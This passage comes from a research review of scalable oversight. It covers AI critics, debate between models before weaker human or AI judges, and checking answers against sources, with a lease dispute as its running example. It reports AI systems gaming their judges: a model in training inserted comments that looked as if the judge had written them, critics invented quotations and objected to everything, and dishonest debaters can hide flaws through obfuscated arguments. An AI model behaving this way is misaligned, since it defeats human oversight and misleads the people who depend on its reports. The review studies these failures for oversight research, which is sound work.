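| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the bottom two rows, judges checked much less when they also saw a critique, so for some judges a critique takes the place of checking. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% of the sampled verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique.

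The evidence that a critic's advantage matters is stronger than the evidence that checking matters. Both conditions were met in three pairings and neither was met in two, so the scores can't be used to separate their effects. Judges that saw a better critic scored within 3 points of that critic, as they would have by copying its verdicts. The evidence for checking comes from the transcripts and from a single AI reviewer's ratings, which no person had spot-checked. Checking should matter most when the critic is wrong, because a judge that copies its verdicts also copies its mistakes.

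A judge told to be sceptical may still check badly. The original instructions for the larger Qwen judge required it to trace an example and to distrust the answerer's defence of its own work. Its score in consultancy rose by 8 points when those passages were removed. In one transcript under the original instructions, the answerer and critic both correctly described a working program, but the judge overruled them by inventing a bug that a line of the program explicitly prevents.

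Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, recommend an audit before anyone relies on this method for a new kind of question. The auditor first uses a small set of questions with known answers to check whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, then reads some transcripts to see whether the judge tests objections or paraphrases them. A tenants' association could run such an audit using a file of settled lease disputes, but a shop owner could not.

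### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A judge can reject a wrong answer without finding the error in it. Suppose the lease answer is wrong because it applies a housing statute to a shop, but a critic tells the shop owner that the statute was repealed last year. The critic's claim is false, but an owner who believes it will be right to distrust the answer. The owner still won't know that the statute covers homes and not shops, and will accept the next answer that makes the same mistake with a statute that is clearly in force.

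Most experiments score only the verdict, so they cannot detect this. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (AAAI, 2026) collected long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong with each flawed one. They asked models whether each answer was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was.

On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o distinguished flawed answers from correct ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at identifying the actual error. The best model on those questions identified the right flaw in 69% of flawed answers. On medical questions, the best model did so in 80%, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

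The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program was correct but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the flaw in the reasoning in 40% of cases, and human programmers did so in 26%. The programmers often disagreed on these cases, so some may have no clear answer. Even so, a correct verdict appears to make faulty reasoning harder to notice.

This matters more as questions get harder. On easy questions, a critic that can see an answer is wrong can usually also say why. Recchia and colleagues warn that on harder questions, critics may increasingly give judges plausible but wrong reasons, and judges may come to rely on rules of thumb that happen to give the right verdict. Scores based on verdicts could stay high until the questions became hard enough for those rules to fail. Checking whether judges found the real flaw would reveal the problem sooner.

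### False alarms and missed errors

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, critics objected to some correct answers and approved many wrong ones. When a critic objected, the answer was right about 3% of the time in the Gemini pairing, 15% in the larger Qwen pairing and 33% in the smaller one. The share of wrong answers that critics approved ranged from 22% in the Gemini pairing to 53% in the gpt-oss pairing. A critic's approval was therefore much less informative than a good critic's objection.

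False objections were more common for code than for logic puzzles. A critic typically traced a correct program step by step, made a mistake and reported a bug. In one case, it skipped the line that updates a counter and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The answerer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. Such a trace looks careful to a reader who does not run the program.

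False alarms also make up a larger share of a critic's flags when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, 64% of the critic's flags are justified. If one in a hundred is wrong, only 14% are. A person who finds about six false alarms for every real error may reasonably stop checking the flags.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI products used by millions of teachers. Its AI evaluators looked for failures in the products' output, but only 0.6% of their flags were justified. The team loosened the marking criteria, chose a suitable model for each evaluator and had the evaluators flag an output only if repeated runs all agreed. The share of justified flags rose to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a test set of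 severe failures. Those cases were deliberately unambiguous, so the result does not show how many subtle failures the revised system misses.

Human experts catch some of an AI evaluator's mistakes, but often do not act on their doubts. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. After seeing the system's ratings, they could revise their own, and did so almost as often when the system was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

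### A code reviewer in daily use

The most extensive experience with critiques comes from software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that examines every proposed change to OpenAI's own code and comments where it finds a problem. By October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. CriticGPT had influenced the design but was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read the entire codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

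OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if the following quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The same calculation works for the shop owner. Suppose a valid objection would save $5,000 by preventing a lost lawsuit, a false one would cost $1,000, and checking costs $200 of the owner's time. The objection is worth raising if it has more than a 20% chance of being correct. If only a lawyer could check it, for $1,500, the threshold would be 42%. Even a fairly unreliable critic is therefore useful when its objections are easy to check.

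Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions they left were positive. These figures don't measure how often the comments were correct, because a programmer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a comment that is right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalls several comments that seemed wrong at first but proved right after an hour of close study. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, and they found it hard to tell which were correct when the code was not their own. If an expert can need an hour to test a single objection, many people will accept or dismiss objections without testing them.

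The reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system, are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The reviewer's comments led to a revision 46% of the time on changes written by Codex, compared with 53% on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. But when they limited the reviewer's computing effort, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

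Trębacz also reports that some programmers now treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. This is *overreliance*, and OpenAI's choice to suppress doubtful comments makes a clean review even weaker evidence of safety. The company has seen fewer cases in which approved code later needed a bug fix, which suggests that the tool helps. Still, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends using it in addition to human review, not as a replacement.

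### The two conditions and the lease

A current model would probably be better at telling right legal answers from wrong ones than the shop owner, who can do little better than guess. *FindTheFlaws* includes a small set of answers on American contract and evidence law. The best model correctly explained 82% of the errors in flawed sentences, compared with 59% for human experts.

The lease answer is harder to fault than those sentences because it quotes the statute accurately but leaves out that the statute applies only to homes. Critics are poor at noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions from the papers. The study did not count false alarms, so combining reviewers may also have produced many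 more of them.

Polished detail may also mislead a critic. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal, and they favoured specific, conventional-looking detail even when it contained the flaw. The lease answer is polished in the same way, with its exact quotation and its rebuttal of the landlord. The owner would do better to ask the critic a specific question, such as which leases the statute covers, than to ask whether the answer is good.

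The form of an objection largely determines whether the owner tests it. The owner can check "The definition in section 2 covers only dwellings" in a few minutes by reading the official text of the statute rather than the critic's quotation of it. The same check would also protect the owner from a false alarm, such as a critic's wrong claim that section 2 includes shops.

A later section might still extend the protection to small businesses, and the owner cannot rule that out without reading the entire statute and the court decisions on it. But after reading the definition, the owner has a good reason not to refuse payment yet and can ask a lawyer the narrow question of whether anything extends this statute to shops.

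## Debate between two models before a weaker judge

If a critic tells the shop owner that the statute covers only homes, a capable answerer can reply that a later section extends coverage to small businesses. The owner then faces another claim they cannot judge. In a debate, the two models keep answering each other until they disagree about something the owner can judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models train by debating each other, and a human's verdict on each debate provides the reward. Once trained, a model can answer questions without holding a debate.

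### From a broad question to one disputed point

Both models first see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

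Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge began with the question of where in the world to go and now has to decide only how long a passport takes. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of defending Alaska, she would have lost, because changing her recommendation counts as admitting defeat.

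A debater also loses if one of its points is refuted, even if it made several others. Human competitive debaters follow almost the opposite rule and lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. The models' stricter rule lets a short debate test a large argument, because a debater might have to defend any part of its case and a single false part could lose the debate.

In the lease question, for example, suppose Alice argues that the repair clause is unenforceable. She can open in two ways, and Bob can reply to each in two ways.

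| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Judge's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A statute forbids such clauses | The landlord has always enforced the clause | Alice wins |
| A statute forbids such clauses | The statute covers only homes | Bob wins |
| The landlord agreed by email to pay for repairs | Emails never count | Alice wins |
| The landlord agreed by email to pay for repairs | That email concerned the windows | Bob wins |

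Alice can win against a strong opponent only if one of her openings beats every reply. Bob has a winning reply to both, so she loses. The owner hears one opening and one reply, but the result depends on all four rows, because each player chose its move with the others in mind. If H(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge rules for Alice on question q after opening x and reply y, she wins with best play exactly when

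∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is an x such that H equals 1 for every y. Longer debates add further moves, alternating "there is" for Alice with "for every" for Bob.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues use this alternation to show how much a debate can help a judge. They replace the human with a *polynomial-time* judge, a procedure whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge checks one model's unopposed answer, it can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions, like a finished sudoku, are quick to check. If two models debate and both play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

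Counting prime numbers is one example of such a debate. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice must then split that range, and she claims one prime between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob challenges 15–16. Alice must now name the prime, and she picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob.

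The judge has done a few additions and checked whether one number is prime. Each challenge halves the range, so Bob could expose a false count of the primes up to a billion in about 30 challenges. If Alice had given the right total, she could have divided it truthfully every time, and Bob would have found no error.

The result depends on assumptions that real debates may not meet. The judge must rule correctly on the last step, and people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The shop owner, who hopes not to pay for the roof, may be a poor judge even of a simple point. The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using two copies of one model is an easy way to make them equal. Finally, the debaters must be real opponents, because two models that both gained from a false answer could agree on it.

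The judge also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody shows the coin. The lease owner has such evidence because the official text of the statute is public.

Finally, the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob always knew which half of the range to challenge because he could count the primes himself. Tests with people showed that debate depends heavily on that ability.

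### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems between human debaters before human judges. They fixed several early problems. For instance, to stop debaters from changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, they introduced cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued. None of their fixes solved what they call the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

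They illustrate it with a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test proves that the factors exist, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, and dividing the range further leaves the same difficulty.

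Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this trick. The physics arguments were harder to recognise because they looked like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and then repeats the process. Eventually some of the claims are false and strong enough to support the wrong answer, but the debater does not need to know which ones.

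Checking a sample of steps does not help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss the false one 90% of the time and see only true steps, just as in a sound argument. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so a judge who accepts this objection will reject many true answers.

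This makes the complexity result much less promising. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. They add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A lawyer may know from long experience that courts would enforce the repair clause, but still lose a debate that requires stating every part of that experience as an explicit claim.

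### Writing out the whole argument

One reply, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have the first model write out its entire reasoning. The second model points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest second model can go through the written steps one at a time, so it can find any flaw.

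The protocol guarantees that the honest model can win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed no matter how long the argument is. In the paper's motivating example, which is similar to the lease, a model drafts a long contract and a person could oversee it by judging only a few sentences.

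People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol allows for this. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for instance, the first model might exclude a study and estimate that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second model disputes this estimate, the organisers ask human raters. The first model wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. This version works well only when small shifts in people's answers have little effect on the final conclusion.

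Both versions require an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, and models that can accurately predict what people would say about each step. The first requirement is more restrictive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in a form a human can judge. The original game avoided this problem by expanding only the disputed part.

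### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer protocol that keeps the debates short but changes the second model's task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats with that claim, and so on, until a human judges the final claim. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she receives it only if she named the right direction.

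Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have to find the false claim and would usually fail. Here he gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Bob no longer needs to know which claim is false, as long as his uncertainty is reasonable.

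Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof by defining stability this way.

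Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence are usually stable in this sense. The 300-step plan for reopening the shop is much less stable, because one wrong step ruins it. Its ρ is 300 if the prover presents all the steps together. If the prover repeatedly splits the plan in half, ρ is only 2 at each split, but the effect multiplies over eight or nine splits, so the method saves little over checking every step.

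The protocol rejects a true answer if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. The guarantee also concerns rewards averaged over many questions, so it gives models a reason to become truthful during training but does not ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate.

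### How people judge debates

The theorems assume that the judge is competent, so experiments have to test whether people are competent judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

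The researchers divided participants among five conditions. In the simplest debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where participants could question the single model, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower and so had more room to improve, but its final accuracy was also about 9 points higher. People who had read a debate still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time.

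Their confidence was somewhat predictive of their accuracy. Of the people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly. Among those who reported at least 75% confidence, 74.0% did. Combining verdicts also helped. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy. A tenants' association could have its members vote on the lease debate, which the shop owner cannot do alone.

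The statements were simple, and the researchers wrote them without having experts verify them. Most participants also probably had no strong feelings about supersonic aircraft. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a more divisive subject, COVID-19, for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the participants could question them.

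Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

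A lone consultant can easily mislead someone who starts out right. In the 140 consultancies where the consultant argued against a correct first answer, participants kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Among all participants who began with the right answer, 12% to 20% abandoned it after a debate, depending on their initial confidence, compared with 27% to 41% after a consultancy. The consultancy figures include sessions in which the consultant argued for the correct answer, so the risk from a misleading consultant was higher.

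### What the judge does not already know

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with much less consistent results.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
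| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, given their high starting scores, and this may partly explain the difference. A debate could give them little new information but could still mislead them, whereas most people had never heard of the topics. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must give up a belief.

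Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In the first test of debate, by Irving and colleagues, a small image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players could not lie about a pixel, so every move gave the judge accurate information about the image.

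Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, similarly let the debaters read a long passage that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the passage. The judge starts out close to guessing. Each accurate quotation gives it evidence, and if one debater quotes selectively, the other can supply the missing sentence. Such an experiment measures how well debate passes on information as well as how well it exposes bad reasoning.

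Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate tended to lower accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model, so it may work best when the difference in capability is moderate. Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge all the information in their code and logic tasks, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

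The shop owner is in a similar position to the judge in the hidden-text experiments. The statute is public, but the owner has not read it and would not know where to look. Two debaters who have to quote it will probably bring up the definition of "tenant". A debate over how courts would weigh two conflicting precedents would help the owner much less, because the owner could not follow the reasoning in dispute.

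A lack of prior knowledge does not explain every result. Humans should be the weakest judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, but they gained from debate, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to below 50%. Small models may be bad at weighing long arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that judging debates is unfamiliar work for models trained to answer questions directly. People also do not always judge better than models. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judges did about as well as people after a debate (69.8% against 70.1%), and AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5%.

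Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to start with a true or false belief about the topic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points from debate, which again suggests that judges benefit when they have something to learn. But a model told to defend a belief and also to abandon it for good reasons may be weighing two instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how people change their minds.

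### When a fact check misleads

A small experiment with Meta's Llama models found that letting the judge check a few of the debaters' claims could make its verdicts worse. The debates were about three invented worlds, so no judge could know the facts in advance. For each question, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could ask a separate model whether the description of the world supported a particular statement.

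| Checks allowed | Wrong side wins before the larger judge | Wrong side wins before the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

In about 60% of the cases where checking turned the larger judge's correct verdict into a wrong one, the checker had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. One statement was that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but nothing about whether anyone disputed it, and the checker rejected the statement. The judge then doubted the honest debater's whole case.

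The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as support for the debater's conclusion. An owner reading the lease answer could make the same mistake by looking up the quotation from the statute, finding it accurate, and feeling surer that the clause is unenforceable. It would be more useful to check the claim the two sides dispute, since they agree on what the quoted section says.

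The larger judge made no errors with 20 checks, though in only 39 debates. Part of the harm came from a crude checker, which could have answered that the text did not address the point. The result is a reason to check the decisive claim carefully, not to avoid checking.

### Errors that a debater can predict

A judge's errors do more damage when a debater can predict them. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of the final questions that debates reach. If the errors are unpredictable, a dishonest debater wins about one debate in a hundred. But if the judge always errs on the same kind of question, a debater who knows this can steer every argument towards such a question and win far more often. The shop owner, for example, probably assumes that "tenant" means anyone who pays rent. A debater defending the false answer would therefore try to narrow the dispute to whether the owner is a tenant, and the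 owner would confidently rule the wrong way.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats such errors as a weakness of debate and looks for ways to strengthen the protocol against them.

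The first evidence on juries is mixed. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a debate, the discussion did not improve their accuracy. In these panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. A jury whose members share an error offers little protection against a debater who exploits it. However, discussion among seven judges drawn from several models and given different personas raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

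### What training changes

In the studies by Carro, Rahman and their colleagues, the debaters were ready-made models following instructions. Training them to win could make them better at exposing errors or better at fooling the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied both effects using mathematics problems. One model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model, which stayed the same throughout training, judged whether the final answer was right, and its verdicts supplied the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training.

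Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that looked as if the judge had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results.

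The improvement in peak accuracy is small. The lasting reliability matters more because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before the model began to fool the judge. In another version, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, and training with a critic gradually taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly.

However, the critics did not become honest. In early trials, they won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge, until the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. Even then, they learned to object to nearly everything, although they had been instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a deliberately weakened judge, they invented quotations and claimed that the other side had misread the problem. Letting the first model reply improved that judge's verdicts, but the first model also became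 more aggressive. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless the designers restrain them. Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics, found that accuracy rose while critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

It is also uncertain whether debate helped in the way the theory predicts. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports an updated version of the 2018 pixel experiment. Debate again protected an unchanging judge from exploitation, but it barely did better than averaging the judge's own verdicts over many random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed mainly to limit manipulation, and there was little sign that the debaters were narrowing a hard question to an easy one.

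### A person who has to decide

Much of this research, including the 2018 proposal, both of its repaired versions and the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, aims to produce models that tell the truth. People who later use such a model, like the shop owner, may never see a debate. In the doubly-efficient protocol, for instance, no human judges anything after training, and the user accepts the first model's answer unless the second model reports a flaw. If the training works, the owner gets more truthful answers but is no better at detecting false ones.

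The experiments by Carro and Rahman and their colleagues come closest to the owner's position, because ordinary people read the arguments and decided for themselves. Together, the experiments give fair evidence that hearing two opposed models is safer than hearing one, but less reason to think that a debate will settle the question, since people still chose wrongly in 30% to 42% of cases. The model on the false side was also simply told to argue its case. A model trained to be skilled at winning debates might mislead people more often.

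Someone with an important decision to make can set up such a debate with existing models. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, which is little time when a lawsuit is at stake. The owner should ask both models to give a section number for every legal claim, so that each claim can be checked against the text. If one model then claims that a later section protects small businesses, the other can ask for the section number, and the owner can look it up.

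## Checking against sources, samples and formal proofs

Asking for a section number is useful because the text of a statute doesn't depend on any model's output. A second opinion, a critique or a debate gives the shop owner more AI output to weigh. The owner can instead test an answer against something independent of AI judgment, such as a published source, a sample of answers that people have verified, or a formal proof that a small program can check. Each of these tests leaves part of the answer unchecked.

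### What a citation has to show

A citation supports an answer if the source exists, is reliable, and says what the answer claims, and if the answerer has not ignored sources that disagree. The lease answer quotes a real statute accurately, so a tool that compared the quotation with the official text would report a match and miss the omitted definition.

The easiest thing to test is whether a source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) recall the New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those pages probably never existed, though a few may have, because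 the archive is incomplete.

Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and then writes a long report, had the highest rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%. In a second set of questions, from 32 fields, the share of links that failed for any reason ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

A simple tool removes most of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests each web address and looks up the ones that fail in the archive. When the models used it to correct their own citations, the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because the sites block automated visitors or charge for access.

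A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations. A program matched each citation to the sentences it appeared to support and fetched the page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in those sentences.

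| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Claims that the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who follows a link from GPT-5.4 will almost always reach a relevant page, but by this measure the page supports the claim less than half the time. The measure may be too strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the AI judge's decisions to calibrate it.

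More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

The number of citations is no better a guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 ranked second in citation frequency and fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

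Journalists find similar problems when they judge such answers themselves. Staff at 22 public broadcasters rated answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with their sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study.

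### Sources that say less than the answer

Even when each citation is accurate, the conclusion can be stronger than the sources allow. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report says a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training models on scattered data, but the cited papers show that the technique reduces the problem without removing it.

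To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. A judge model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence. For every system and question set, it rated at least 22% of the conclusions as materially too strong. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a person who rated a sample without seeing the judge's scores agreed with only 62% of its "materially too strong" ratings.

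One cause is that the systems cite pages without opening them. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the pages it didn't open, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract that short could easily include the rule about roof repairs but omit the definition of "tenant".

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions that were materially too strong fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. The owner can do the same by pasting the whole statute into the conversation and asking which leases it covers.

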